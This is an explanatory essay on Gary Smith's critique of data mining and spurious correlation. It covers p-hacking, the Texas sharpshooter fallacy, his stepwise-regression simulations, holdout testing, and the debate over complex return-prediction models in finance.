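# Gary Smith on data mining, spurious correlation and the Texas sharpshooter fallacy

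## How chance patterns come to look like discoveries

Gary Smith is an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College who has spent much of his career rechecking surprising statistical claims. Pomona College's *Gary N. Smith* lists papers on hurricane names, stock ticker symbols and the supposed curse of the Baseball Hall of Fame. He brought this work to general readers in *Standard Deviations* (2014), which had a new edition in 2024. He later wrote *The AI Delusion* (2018) and *Distrust* (2023), as well as two books with Jay Cordes, *The 9 Pitfalls of Data Science* (2019) and *The Phantom Pattern Problem* (2020). He also writes often for Mind Matters, the online outlet of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, where he is a senior fellow. The Center promotes what it calls human exceptionalism, but Smith's statistical argument doesn't depend on that position.

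Smith's argument is mostly about whether the theory or the data comes first. In the kind of study he approves of, a researcher starts with a theory and then collects data that could prove it wrong. In what he calls data mining, the researcher searches the data for patterns without a hypothesis and thinks of an explanation later, if at all. Many people use the term neutrally for any automated search of a large data set, but Smith uses it as a criticism. He argues that searching without a hypothesis mostly turns up coincidences, and that the usual statistical tests do little to weed them out.

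### What the 5 percent test assumes

In *How (not) to deal with missing data*, Smith retells the classic illustration of those tests, a tea tasting. Muriel Bristol refused a cup of tea because her colleague, the statistician Ronald Fisher, had poured the milk in first. Fisher doubted that she could taste the difference, so he gave her eight cups, four poured each way, and she got all eight right. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so a guesser would get all eight right one time in 70, or 1.4% of the time. That figure is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Fisher recommended ignoring results with p-values above 5%, and researchers still call results with p-values below that cutoff "statistically significant".

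The chance that Bristol was guessing depends partly on how believable her claim was to begin with, so a p-value of 1.4% does not mean there is a 1.4% chance that she was guessing.

The test works well when the theory comes first. Doctors knew that blood clots can trigger heart attacks and that aspirin inhibits clotting, so in the 1980s researchers gave aspirin or a placebo to 22,000 male doctors. Smith reports that 171 men in the placebo group had nonfatal heart attacks, compared with 99 in the aspirin group, a gap that luck alone would produce about once in 100,000 trials.

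But the 5% figure holds only for a single test, chosen before anyone has looked at the data. Suppose a researcher runs 20 independent tests of things that have no effect. The chance that all 20 come out insignificant is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one "significant" finding is about 64%. Fourteen tests are enough to make a false discovery more likely than not.

A researcher can end up running 20 tests without planning to. Smith describes one who looks at everyone together, then at men and women separately, then at seniors. The researcher first defines seniors as people over 65, and when that fails, tries 55, 60, 70 and 75. This is data torturing, which most researchers call p-hacking. Because the subgroups overlap, the tests are not independent, and the chance of a false hit will usually be lower than the simple sum gives, but still well above the 5% that the researcher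 will report.

Data mining can also turn up chance patterns, because it searches through large numbers of possible relationships. In *The paradox of big data* (2020), Smith cites a study by Yukun Liu and Aleh Tsyvinski, who estimated 810 coefficients relating bitcoin returns to a wide range of variables, including the share prices of companies that make cardboard boxes. They found 63 significant at the 10% level, fewer than the roughly 81 expected from random numbers.

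Smith could do that calculation only because Liu and Tsyvinski reported how many coefficients they had tried. HARKing, short for hypothesizing after the results are known, hides that information. The researcher finds a pattern, makes up a theory to fit it, and writes the paper as though the theory had come first. In Mind Matters' *Data Mining* (2020), Smith treats HARKing and data mining as names for the same thing, but researchers can mine data without HARKing, as Liu and Tsyvinski did. "We don't give explanations," they said, "we just document this behavior."

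The failed tests may also have been run by other people. Paul, an octopus in a German aquarium, picked the winners of 12 out of 14 football matches in 2008 and 2010 by opening food boxes with flags on them. Coin tosses would do that well less than 1% of the time. Smith's explanation is partly that Paul seems to have liked the German flag, and Germany usually won. It is also that many people try to make animals predict sports results, and newspapers don't write about the animals that get them wrong. Journal editors similarly favor significant results. Smith cites a survey of psychology journals in which 97% of the published tests were significant, which cannot be true of all the tests psychologists ran.

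To gauge the damage, Smith cites John Ioannidis, a medical researcher who followed up 45 of the most respected studies claiming that a treatment worked. Other researchers had retested 34 of them on larger samples. They confirmed 20, found much smaller benefits in seven and found none in another seven. That is a poor record for the best of medicine, but far better than worthless treatments would have achieved, since at a 5% cutoff fewer than two of 34 flukes should survive a retest.

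### Two sharpshooters

Smith's favourite image for this is the Texas sharpshooter, whose story he tells in two versions. In the first, which he gave in Mind Matters' *Can AI Combat Misleading Medical Research?* (2019), the man paints a thousand targets on a barn, fires, hits one of them, and erases the rest. In the second, he fires at a bare wall and then paints a target around the hole.

The second story is the traditional one, and it came to Smith from epidemiology. According to *Texas Sharpshooter Fallacy*, Seymour Grufferman used it in 1977, already with a Texan marksman, to criticise reports of leukemia clusters. Investigators would notice two or more cases in one place, then choose the area and period that made the cluster look tightest. The name "Texas sharpshooter effect" was in print by 1982, and "Texas sharpshooter fallacy" by 1992. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter*,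 the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers reports finding a much earlier version of the joke, with a barn door and a piece of chalk, in John Venn's *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Wagenmakers also quotes Cicero's remark that anyone who shoots at a mark all day will sometimes hit it, but he points out that this is a different trick. Cicero's archer is more like Smith's first Texan, since both succeed by having many chances.

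If a researcher discloses 20 targets, a reader can correct for them, most simply by dividing the usual 5% cutoff by 20 and requiring a p-value below 0.25%. If the researcher draws the target after the shot, the reader can't make this correction, because nobody knows how many other targets the researcher would have accepted.

Smith illustrates the first version with a study of coffee. In 1981 Brian MacMahon and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that coffee drinkers had more pancreatic cancer, and MacMahon gave up coffee himself. Robert Marks, who directs the Walter Bradley Center, summarises Smith's account in *Study Shows Eating Raisins Causes Plantar Warts*. He writes that the team tried smoking, alcohol, cigars and tea, and found its link with coffee.

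MacMahon's coffee study is a messier example than the sharpshooter's barn. Coffee was not an entirely new target, since Cuckle and Kinlen (1981) mention in *Coffee and cancer of the pancreas* that an earlier researcher had found the same correlation in international data in 1970. Smith also offers a second explanation that doesn't involve chance. MacMahon's comparison group came from the same doctors as the cancer patients, and many of them had ulcers or other stomach trouble and had stopped drinking coffee. That would make the cancer patients look like heavy coffee drinkers in a study of any size, and again in a second study that recruited people the same way. Fresh data can therefore expose a coincidence, but will not expose a bad comparison group unless somebody also corrects that group.

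Later researchers fixed it by recording what healthy people drank and waiting to see who fell ill. The review *Environmental Risk Factors of Pancreatic Cancer* covers two such studies, and the results of both are compatible with no effect. Among 309,797 British women who had never smoked, those who drank five or more cups a day had 0.87 times the risk of the comparison group, with a margin of error from 0.64 to 1.18. Among 457,366 American adults, the figure for six or more cups was 1.24, with a margin from 0.93 to 1.65.

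Smith goes further and says that coffee reduces the chances of cancer. Ran, Wang and Sun (2016) offer some support for this in *Coffee Consumption and Pancreatic Cancer Risk*. They pooled 20 studies and put the risk for the heaviest drinkers at 0.75 times that of the lightest, but they advised caution about the result, and the two large studies do not support it. "No link" looks like the safer reading. Striking results still turn up in subgroups, however. A Japanese study described in *Overview of the Epidemiology of Pancreatic Cancer Focusing on the JACC Study* found no overall association, yet men who drank four or more cups a day died of pancreatic cancer at 3.19 times the rate of men who drank none. Men at all four lower levels of consumption had lower death rates from the disease than the men who drank none.

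Smith himself investigated a case of the second version. In 2001 a group led by D. P. Phillips reported in the *British Medical Journal* that Chinese and Japanese Americans die of heart disease unusually often on the fourth of the month. They attributed the extra deaths to fear, because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death" in Cantonese, Mandarin and Japanese. Smith reanalyzed the same data and published a reply in 2002. He found that the excess appeared only if several categories of heart disease were left out. He also looked at accidents and suicides, which should also rise if the date distressed people, and according to McGill University's account he found no excess there either.

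In *Is four a deadly number for the Chinese?*, Panesar, Chan and colleagues (2003) used fresh data: 17,346 cardiac deaths in Hong Kong, where the superstition is if anything stronger. They used the same disease categories as Phillips and counted the 4th, 14th and 24th as unlucky days. By the ordinary calendar, those days averaged 575 deaths and the other days 572. By the lunar calendar, which governs Chinese festivals, the unlucky days averaged slightly fewer deaths than the others, 577 against 588.

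Phillips did have a real hypothesis, the fear of four, and Smith's recheck does not establish when the group settled on its categories. It does show that the result depended on which categories the group used. J. B. Rhine's experiments on extrasensory perception at Duke University in the 1930s are a clearer example of the sharpshooter fallacy. Kordahl (2015), in *Data Grubbers*, a review of *Standard Deviations*, describes how Rhine compared people's guesses with past cards as well as future ones and counted negative correlations as well as positive ones. When a correlation faded, Rhine attributed the change to a "decline effect".

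Smith's discussion of the second fallacy mentions Diederik Stapel, the Dutch psychologist who claimed that messy rooms make people racist. His case does not belong there, because he committed fraud by fabricating data and we can't learn anything about chance from it.

### The licence plate and the coins

The physicist Richard Feynman once joked to an audience that, out of the millions of licence plates in the state, he had amazingly seen ARW 357 on the way in. Smith calls the mistake behind the joke the Feynman trap. With three letters and three digits there are about 17.6 million possible plates, so Feynman was very unlikely to see that particular one, but he was certain to see some plate in a car park. A p-value calculated for a pattern that someone noticed afterwards has the same defect, because the calculation assumes the pattern was specified before anyone looked at the data.

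Coin flips put numbers on this. Any given block of ten flips comes up all heads or all tails with a probability of 2 in 1,024, or 0.002. A hundred flips contain 91 such blocks and a thousand flips contain 991, and though the blocks overlap, the chances pile up. Smith gives these figures:

| Number of flips | Probability of a streak of 10 or more | Longest streak with a better-than-even chance |
|---|---|---|
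| 10 | 0.002 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.087 | 7 |
| 500 | 0.385 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.623 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.000 | 20 |

A streak that would be surprising in ten coin flips is more likely than not in a thousand. Someone who also looks for other patterns, such as strict alternation or two heads and a tail repeating, has many more chances to find something striking in the same flips. Searching more variables has the same effect as flipping more coins, which is the basis of what Smith calls the paradox of big data.

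Smith argues that people fall for chance patterns because they evolved to notice patterns. In his account, ancestors who noticed that dark clouds bring rain, or that a rustle in the brush may be a predator, left more descendants. This may be true, but one can explain almost any human trait this way after the fact.

### Where else would hypotheses come from?

Smith agrees, up to a point, with the objection that scientists get their ideas from observation. Genetics began when Gregor Mendel grew tens of thousands of pea plants, saw that crossing green-seeded with yellow-seeded plants gave green or yellow seeds and never a blend, and then devised a theory to fit. A pattern can also be worth acting on before it is fully explained. Scientific American's *So Far, Big Data Is Small Potatoes* gives the example of smoking, whose correlation with cancer led to campaigns that saved lives, although scientists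 still do not know exactly how smoking causes the disease.

Smith accepts searching data for patterns, as long as nobody counts the search as a test. He recommends checking a theory that came from the data against common sense, meaning there should be a plausible reason for the pattern, and against fresh data that played no part in suggesting the theory.

Common sense, the first antidote, is the shaky one. The economist Timothy Taylor, who broadly agrees with Smith, observes in Conversable Economist's *Sounding an Alarm on Data Mining* (2020) that a researcher who keeps some correlations as meaningful and drops others produced by the same procedure is choosing on grounds other than statistics. Smith's common sense is also such a ground, and Kordahl complains that Smith never gives a rule for telling a sensible reason from a silly one. Smith trusts the long-run ratio of soybean prices to corn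 prices because soybeans cost about 2.5 times as much to grow, and he distrusts the ratio of gold to silver prices because nothing keeps it stable. Kordahl asks whether the growing cost is anything more than another correlation.

A reason helps when the evidence for it comes from somewhere other than the pattern it explains. The explanation based on farmers' spending meets this test, because one can check what farmers spend without looking at the price series. Many reasons lack such independent evidence, and a clever person can produce one for nearly any pattern. The reported excess of deaths on the fourth of the month had a respectable mechanism, psychological stress acting on the heart, but it did not appear in data from Hong Kong. Smith himself has reported that stocks with clever ticker symbols beat the market, a finding that a reader relying only on common sense might dismiss as coincidence.

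A real effect can also come with a wrong explanation. One of Smith's models of good practice is James Lind, a naval doctor who in 1747 tested six remedies for scurvy, each on a different pair of sailors. The pair given oranges and lemons recovered. Physicians of the day wrongly thought scurvy was a digestive disorder, and they recommended vinegar and sea water as well as fruit. The British navy's decision in 1795 to add lemon juice to the sailors' rum settled the matter, because scurvy then all but disappeared from its ships, as Smith tells it.

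## What happens when more variables are searched

Smith used computer simulations to measure how well a search for patterns works as the number of variables grows. He generated the data himself, so he knew which variables mattered and could count how often a search found them. He first reported the simulations in *Step away from stepwise* (2018) and extended them in *The paradox of big data* by also varying the number of observations.

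### How the simulations work

Each simulation starts with a list of candidate variables. The computer fills in their values with independent random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. It then picks five of them at random to be the true variables and uses them to produce the outcome:

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₃ + β₄X₄ + β₅X₅ + v

The Xs are the five true variables, the βs are randomly drawn coefficients, and v is random noise with a standard deviation of 20. The other candidates are nuisance variables, which have no effect on Y but may correlate with it by chance.

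Smith's 2020 paper says the coefficients ranged from 2 to 4, but his results fit the range he used in 2018, 1 to 2, positive or negative. With coefficients of 2 to 4, a perfect model's predictions would correlate with the outcome at about 0.86, but his best models level off near 0.65.

Checking every combination is impractical because there are 19.4 trillion ways to choose up to 10 variables from 100. Smith therefore used forward stepwise regression, which needs only 955 regressions to pick ten. The procedure starts with no variables and adds the one with the lowest p-value. It then tests each remaining variable alongside those already chosen, and repeats until none has a p-value below 0.05.

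Smith let the procedure see only half the observations. He then used the finished equation to predict the outcome in the other half, and repeated the whole exercise 100,000 times for each setting. These are the averages when the procedure had 100 observations to work with:

| Candidate variables | Variables chosen | Nuisance share of those chosen | In-sample correlation | Out-of-sample correlation |
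|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.50 | 0 | 0.657 | 0.606 |
| 10 | 4.74 | 0.055 | 0.663 | 0.600 |
| 50 | 6.99 | 0.371 | 0.714 | 0.543 |
| 100 | 10.71 | 0.599 | 0.780 | 0.478 |
| 500 | 97.84 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 0.266 |
| 1,000 | 97.88 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.245 |

As the list of candidate variables grows, the equation fits the half of the data used to estimate it more closely but predicts the other half less accurately. With 100 candidates, it contains an average of 10.71 variables, about 4.3 true and 6.4 nuisance. A 5% cutoff alone would let in about 4.75 of the 95 nuisance variables. The rest probably get in because each one that passes by chance fits some of the noise, which makes it easier for the next to pass. With 1,000 candidates, this continues until the equation has almost as many variables as observations and can fit any data perfectly.

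The out-of-sample correlations make the larger searches look better than they are, because a model can get the direction of its predictions roughly right and their size badly wrong. In the 2018 paper, Smith also reports the typical (root mean square) error. For someone who ignored every variable and always guessed the average outcome, it would be about 26.3. The out-of-sample error was 21.09 with 10 candidate variables, 24.90 with 100 and 36.35 with 250, so searching 250 candidates gave worse predictions than always guessing the average.

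### Crowding out

Smith also warns that nuisance variables can displace true ones, which he calls crowding out. Further testing may show that the nuisance variables are useless, but it won't recover the true variables the search missed. With 100 candidate variables and 100 observations, the equation lacks at least one of the five true variables about half the time.

Crowding out explains only part of that loss. With 10 candidates, the procedure misses a true variable in 40% of runs. Even with no nuisance variables, it picks an average of 4.50 of the five true variables, because 100 noisy observations are sometimes too few for a real effect to be significant at the 5% level.

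The effect is much clearer in a second version of the 2018 simulations, in which each variable is a random walk, meaning that each value is the previous one plus a random step. Many economic series behave like this, and two such series can easily seem to move together for a while. Smith found that the equation included all five true variables in 95.5% of runs with 10 candidates, 54.2% with 100 and 4.1% with 1,000.

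### More variables or more observations

"Big data" can mean more variables or more observations. In Smith's tables, adding variables lowers the out-of-sample correlation and adding observations raises it. With 100 candidate variables, the correlation is 0.280 when the procedure has 50 observations to learn from, 0.478 with 100, 0.618 with 500 and 0.632 with 1,000, which is almost as high as the 0.645 it reaches with only the true variables on the list. Collecting more observations therefore largely fixes the problem of having many variables relative to observations.

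In Smith's table, with 100 nuisance variables and no true ones, the average in-sample correlation fell from 0.549 with 100 observations to 0.164 with 1,000. In the text, he mistakenly gives the second figure as 1.000, which comes from the column for 1,000 variables. The error makes it seem that more observations strengthened the spurious correlation.

More observations also prevent most crowding out. With 500 observations and 1,000 candidates, the procedure selects an average of 97.68 variables. About five of those are true variables, so it almost always finds all the true ones. But Smith gave all his true variables sizeable effects, and a search could still miss weaker ones.

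Adding observations does less to reduce the nuisance share. With 100 candidates, it falls from 0.783 to 0.599 and then 0.498 as the observations rise from 50 to 500, but it is still 0.491 at 1,000. It levels off because a 5% cutoff admits about 5% of the nuisance variables however much data there is. If 4.75 of them get in along with all five true variables, nearly half the variables in the equation are nuisance variables. Extra observations do shrink the coefficients on those variables, so they spoil the predictions less.

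A stricter cutoff would remove nearly all of the nuisance variables. With 1,000 observations, the weakest true variable in the design has a coefficient about eight standard errors from zero. Dividing the 5% cutoff by 100 would therefore keep all five true variables and let in a nuisance variable only about once in 20 runs. So the paradox of big data holds for a researcher who keeps adding variables without tightening the test, but not for large data sets in general.

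### What Calude and Longo prove

Smith says his simulations illustrate a mathematical argument that Calude and Longo make in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016). Their argument draws on Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when some kind of order is unavoidable. For instance, any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers to one another. Similarly, every string of nine 0s and 1s has three equal digits at evenly spaced positions, although the eight-digit string 01100110 does not.

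Calude and Longo apply general versions of these theorems to databases. For a broad class of regularities and any chosen pattern size, every large enough database must contain a pattern of that size, even if a random number generator produced all the data. So the mere existence of a pattern in a huge database is not evidence of anything.

Calude and Longo also argue that most correlations are spurious, meaning that they appear in a randomly generated database. They prove this by counting strings of digits. Nearly all long strings are random in the sense that no program much shorter than the string can produce it. They put the chance that a string of 2,048 bits can be shortened by 13.6% at less than 10^-82. But 13.6% is also the average reduction they quote for the best file compression software. The files people store are therefore nothing like typical random strings, and a count over all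 possible databases reveals little about the ones people collect.

The theorems also don't establish what share of the patterns an algorithm selects will be useful. In Smith's simulations, that share depends heavily on the proportion of candidate variables that are true. When five of 10 candidates are true, 5.5% of the chosen variables are nuisance variables, and when five of 1,000 are true, 96.9% are. Nobody knows the corresponding proportion in a real database. Real variables can also be correlated with each other, which Smith deliberately excluded, so a variable with no effect of its own can still help to predict an outcome. Education, for example, may help to predict spending because it is correlated with income. Calude and Longo accept that data analytics has had many successes, but they object to the idea that correlation can replace theory.

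### Is stepwise regression to blame?

Smith writes that his results come from data mining in general and not from stepwise regression, which he calls "simply a practical data mining tool". His simulations can't establish this, because he didn't run any other method on the same data.

Statisticians had complained for decades that stepwise regression reports p-values as though each variable had been given a single planned test, and in 1995 an educational psychology journal told authors not to submit papers that used it. Stepwise regression can also give different predictions when the same information is entered in a different form. For example, a model of consumer spending can use current income and long-run income, or long-run income and the gap between the two, and ordinary regression gives the same predictions either way. Researchers kept using stepwise regression despite the criticism.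 Smith cites a survey of three ecology and animal behaviour journals in which 57% of the 2004 papers reporting multiple regressions had used a stepwise method.

Smith does mention better methods. One is to choose variables by how well they predict data left out of the fitting, and he acknowledges that others have reported good results with it. Another is shrinkage, which keeps all the variables but penalises large coefficients. Ridge regression, the standard example, looks for the coefficients that minimise

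(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared coefficients)

where a larger λ pulls the coefficients closer to zero. A lucky nuisance variable then has only a small influence, whereas stepwise regression gives it a full-sized coefficient as soon as it passes the test. Bayesian methods generalise the idea by letting the researcher state in advance how large each coefficient is likely to be.

Smith objects that ridge regression amounts to assuming that every coefficient is probably near zero, which is an odd assumption about variables an expert has picked. But his simulations are about a thousand variables that nobody picked, and for those the assumption is sensible.

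### When more parameters than observations can work

Many machine learning models have more parameters than observations, fit their training data perfectly, and still predict well. This looks impossible judging by Smith's table. *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly 2025) explains it using the ratio of parameters to observations. Bryan Kelly is a finance professor at Yale who also works for the investment firm AQR.

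While the ratio is well below 1, the model behaves like an ordinary regression. As the ratio approaches 1, the model becomes just flexible enough to fit every observation exactly, including the noise. Only one set of coefficients does this, and it tends to contain extreme values that give terrible predictions. Above 1, infinitely many sets fit perfectly, so the software can choose the one with the smallest coefficients.

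Adding parameters lets a model fit the same data with smaller coefficients. Suppose there is one observation, with an outcome of 2 and every variable equal to 1. With one variable, the coefficient has to be 2. With four variables, each coefficient can be 0.5, and the sum of the squared coefficients drops from 4 to 1. Smaller coefficients make predictions steadier, so the error falls again after its peak. Researchers call this pattern double descent. When a model fits the noise in its training data and still predicts well, they call that benign overfitting.

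Stepwise regression with 1,000 candidates is close to the worst point on this curve, since it uses about 98 variables to fit 100 observations. A model using all 1,000 variables with the smallest possible coefficients would have a typical error of about 26.6 in Smith's design, according to the standard formulas, compared with 38.28 for stepwise regression. But guessing the average gives an error of 26.3, so the larger model would do about as well as using no variables at all. Its out-of-sample correlation would be about 0.13, lower than the 0.245 from stepwise regression.

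Double descent therefore doesn't make a search through unrelated variables reliable. Large models do better when many of their variables carry the same signal, but Smith draws his variables independently, so they share no signal. Laguerre (2026) points out in *Is sophistication a panacea?* that large models also need data without too much noise. That is a problem in finance, where models rarely explain more than 5% of the variation in returns.

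### The "virtue of complexity" dispute

The boldest claim for large models has nevertheless come from finance. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Malamud, Kelly and Zhou argued that simple models severely understate how predictable the stock market is. Kelly's advice is to "use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features.

They tested this on monthly US stock market returns from 1926 to 2020. They began with 15 predictors, such as the dividend-price ratio and the previous month's return, and turned them into as many as 12,000 features by taking random combinations and passing each through a sine function. They trained the model on only the 12 months before each forecast. Kelly reports that the trading strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio (its average return above the safe rate, divided by its volatility) of 0.4. Its advantage over holding the market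 had a t-statistic of 2.9, well above the threshold of about 2 that researchers usually require.

This differs somewhat from the practice Smith attacks, because finance researchers had already proposed most of the 15 predictors, and the 12,000 features contain no information beyond those 15. But it challenges his advice to keep models small, and learning anything about the stock market from 12 observations would be remarkable.

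*Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) argues that the model did not learn this. When there are far more features than months, the forecast becomes a weighted average of the 12 past returns, with the most weight on months whose predictors resemble today's. Those are usually the latest months because the predictors mostly move slowly, so the model bets on the market when it has recently gone up, which investors call a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, every past month looks less like the present and the model makes smaller bets.

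Nagel built a simple rule that does the same thing, with weights that decline steadily over the 12 months and bets that shrink when the predictors are volatile. In his version of the test, the t-statistic for the advantage over the market was 2.4 for the complex model and 3.7 for the simple rule. When he controlled for the simple rule's returns, the complex model's t-statistic fell to 0.9.

In his most telling experiment, Nagel used artificial returns that tended to reverse, so a rise was likely to precede a fall. A model that learned from its data should have switched to betting against recent movements, but this one kept following momentum and lost money. Nagel also scrambled the predictors to remove most of their information about future returns while keeping their slow movement, and the strategy earned nearly as much as before. He concludes that it made money because momentum happened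 to work over the period, and almost all of the gains came before the 1970s.

Other critics questioned how the original team measured success. Berk objected that the published Sharpe ratios were averages over 1,000 random sets of features, which no investor could have earned. Buncic found that larger models lost their advantage if one averaged the forecasts before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud answered that an average of many small models is in effect a large model. This is a fair point about Buncic's comparison, but it does not affect Nagel's, because the averaging method makes little difference for the very large models he studied.

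Buncic also objected that the model had no intercept, the constant term that most regressions include. According to the Korean university slides *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud replied that they left it out to stop the model from picking up the momentum effect. If Nagel is right, the model picked up momentum anyway. The intercept is still debated, and *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) puts it back into the model.

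Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, maintain that the challenges "ultimately have little bearing" on their theory or their findings. Nagel's experiments undermine the stock market result as evidence that the model learned from 12 months of data, though they don't refute the mathematics of double descent. The case for using as many features as possible also looks weak. According to *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), the benefits of complexity in the original study run out at about 10 features per observation in the theory and about 50 in the data, or 600 features for 12 months.

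Laguerre takes a position between these, that large models can work under some conditions. He compares ridge regression on random features with a forecast that ignores the features, and shows that if the penalty on large coefficients is below a certain level, the ridge model cannot forecast better, however strong the signal. With a large enough penalty it can, unless the signal is spread evenly over all the directions in which the features vary. If the signal is weaker in the later data than in the data used for fitting, extra features make the damage worse. Laguerre then set the penalty to account for this danger, and the resulting portfolios outperformed a strategy of betting that recent price movements would reverse.

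## Whether testing on further data is a cure

A standard safeguard against coincidences in data mining is to set part of the data aside as a holdout, search the rest, and check whether any pattern found there also appears in the holdout. Smith agrees that this check is valuable. He imagines a 3D printer making 1,000 pebbles whose colour, size and bumpiness are unrelated. An algorithm that searches 500 of them may find that yellow pebbles tend to be bumpy, but this coincidental pattern will probably not appear in the other 500.

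If a pattern found in one half of the data fails in the other, the algorithm can keep looking until it finds one that holds in both. With enough characteristics to search, it is certain to succeed. Smith concludes that data mining with a holdout sample is still data mining, and that only fresh data can show whether a pattern will last.

### Passing the test twice

If all the variables are random numbers, about one correlation in 20 will be significant at the 5% level in the first half of the data, and one in 20 of those will be significant again in the second half. So one in 400 passes both tests, and a search through 10,000 correlations leaves about 25 that look confirmed. Smith's figure of 25 includes correlations that are positive in one half and negative in the other. Leaving those out cuts the number to 12 or 13.

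Those 12 or 13 pass because the researcher tested all 500 first-round winners on the holdout. A researcher who tests only the best one, once, has at most a 5% chance of being fooled, however many correlations they tried in the first half. Someone who wants to test all 500 can divide the cutoff by 500, though some weak but real relationships will then fail too. Repeated testing on the holdout does harm when the researcher doesn't count the attempts.

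Conversable Economist describes how Smith searched three years of Donald Trump's tweets using 10-fold cross-validation, which fits a model on nine tenths of the data, tests it on the remaining tenth, and repeats this for each tenth. The algorithm predicted that Moscow's low temperature would be 3.30°F higher four days after a one-standard-deviation increase in Trump's use of the word "ever". It also linked his use of "democrat" to a random variable Smith had made up. Cross-validation didn't prevent these spurious correlations because the algorithm could try many words and keep the ones that happened to pass.

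In 2018 Smith also ran his stepwise simulations with 100 nuisance variables and no true ones, so every equation was worthless. The typical error averaged 16.30 in-sample and 23.76 out-of-sample. But in 8% of runs the out-of-sample error came within 10% of the in-sample error, and in 2% it was lower. With random walks, those figures rose to 15% and 5%. Smith says a persistent data miner could easily find a useless model that does almost as well out-of-sample as in-sample.

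The holdout test worked better in this experiment than he suggests. The outcome was noise with a standard deviation of 20, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 20. The equations did worse than that on average, which is a good reason to reject them. Comparing the two errors is a weaker test, because an equation that barely fits the first half has little accuracy to lose in the second. The 8% rate is also across separate data sets. A miner with one set of 100 variables gets only one stepwise equation, and would need about a dozen new sets to find one that passed.

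### Reusing a test set

If researchers fix all their models before seeing any test scores, there is a limit to how misleading the scores can be. Suppose they test k models on n cases and record how often each model is right. With 95% confidence, every model's measured accuracy is within

√( ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n) )

of its true accuracy. The formula adds up the chances that each model's score is badly wrong. Those chances shrink exponentially as n grows, so even a huge number of models widens the margin only slowly. In percentage points, the margins are:

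| Models tested | 100 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 23.0 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 29.6 | 3.0 |

Testing a million models instead of one roughly doubles the margin, while having 100 times as many cases divides it by ten.

This is compatible with Smith's one in 400. One unrelated variable in 20 will pass a 5% test however large the holdout is. But a correlation needs to be about 0.20 to pass with 100 observations, and only about 0.02 with 10,000. The miner finds just as many flukes in the larger data set, but their small correlations show that they are nearly useless for prediction.

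The guarantee weakens when researchers use earlier test scores to design their next model, because the new model then depends on the test data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed how large the resulting error can be in *The reusable holdout* (2015). They generated 10,000 random variables and random yes-or-no labels for 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases. They then kept the variables that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets and combined them into one model. It scored about 63% on the holdout, although no model could beat 50% on fresh data. If they had fixed 10,000 models beforehand, the margin under the formula would have been about 2.5 points.

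Their remedy is a program that controls the researcher's access to the holdout. If a model does about equally well on the training data and the holdout, the program reports only the training score. Otherwise it reports the holdout score with random noise added. The researcher then learns too little about the holdout to fit a model to its quirks. In the same experiment, the holdout accuracy stayed near 50%.

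In practice, reusing test data seems to do less damage than this experiment might suggest. Kaggle runs machine learning contests in which entrants can submit many models and see their scores on one part of the test data. A second, hidden part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, compared the two sets of scores in more than 100 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

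Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) tried something similar with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare models. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on newly collected photographs, which Recht's team thought were probably a little harder. But the models that did best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones too. If researchers had mostly been fitting the quirks of the old test set, the newer models should have lost their lead.

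Image recognition has strong patterns and plenty of test cases. Smith takes many of his examples from finance, where the patterns are weak, the history is short, and a relationship can disappear because traders have learned about it. Testing on data held out from the same years can't show whether that will happen.

### Google searches for "debt"

One of Smith's clearest examples is a strategy for trading the Dow Jones Industrial Average based on a three-week moving average of Google searches for the word "debt". In Mind Matters' *The Core Problem with Large Language Models*, he reports that the strategy returned 23.0% a year over the seven years of the original study, compared with 2.2% for buying and holding. Over the next seven years, it returned 2.81% a year, compared with 8.60% for buying and holding.

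The study compared 98 search terms, and "debt" performed best. The best of 98 useless terms would also have looked impressive, so coincidence is the most likely explanation. But the later failure doesn't prove it was coincidence, because a real pattern could also have vanished after traders read the study.

### The bitcoin study

The bitcoin study fits Smith's argument less well. Many of its regressions were meant to find out whether bitcoin is related to anything at all, yet he treats the shortage of significant coefficients, 63 where chance would give about 81, as a sign that the search was pointless. In *Risks and Returns of Cryptocurrency*, Liu and Tsyvinski (2018) asked whether bitcoin behaves like a stock, a currency or a precious metal. They included the Canadian dollar, which Smith calls a "whimsical" variable, along with four other currencies to test the popular idea that bitcoin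 is a new kind of money.

If bitcoin is unlike all of these assets, most of the coefficients should be insignificant, and they were. The paper also tried 155 factors that finance researchers have used to predict stock returns. Four were significant, fewer than the 15 or so expected by chance. For this part of the paper, a count of significant coefficients below 81 supports the conclusion.

A statistically insignificant result is not strong evidence that there is no effect, because bitcoin's price swings so much that even a large effect can be insignificant. Liu and Tsyvinski estimated that bitcoin rose 3.34% for every 1% rise in the stock market, but the estimate was not significant.

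Smith's criticism fits the industry results better. These regressions compared each industry's stock returns with bitcoin's returns over the same period, so they were not forecasts either. But Liu and Tsyvinski presented them as an index of potential winners and losers from blockchain, the technology behind bitcoin. The evidence for such an index was very weak. In their broadest grouping, four of 30 industries had results significant at the 10% level, and about three would be expected by chance.

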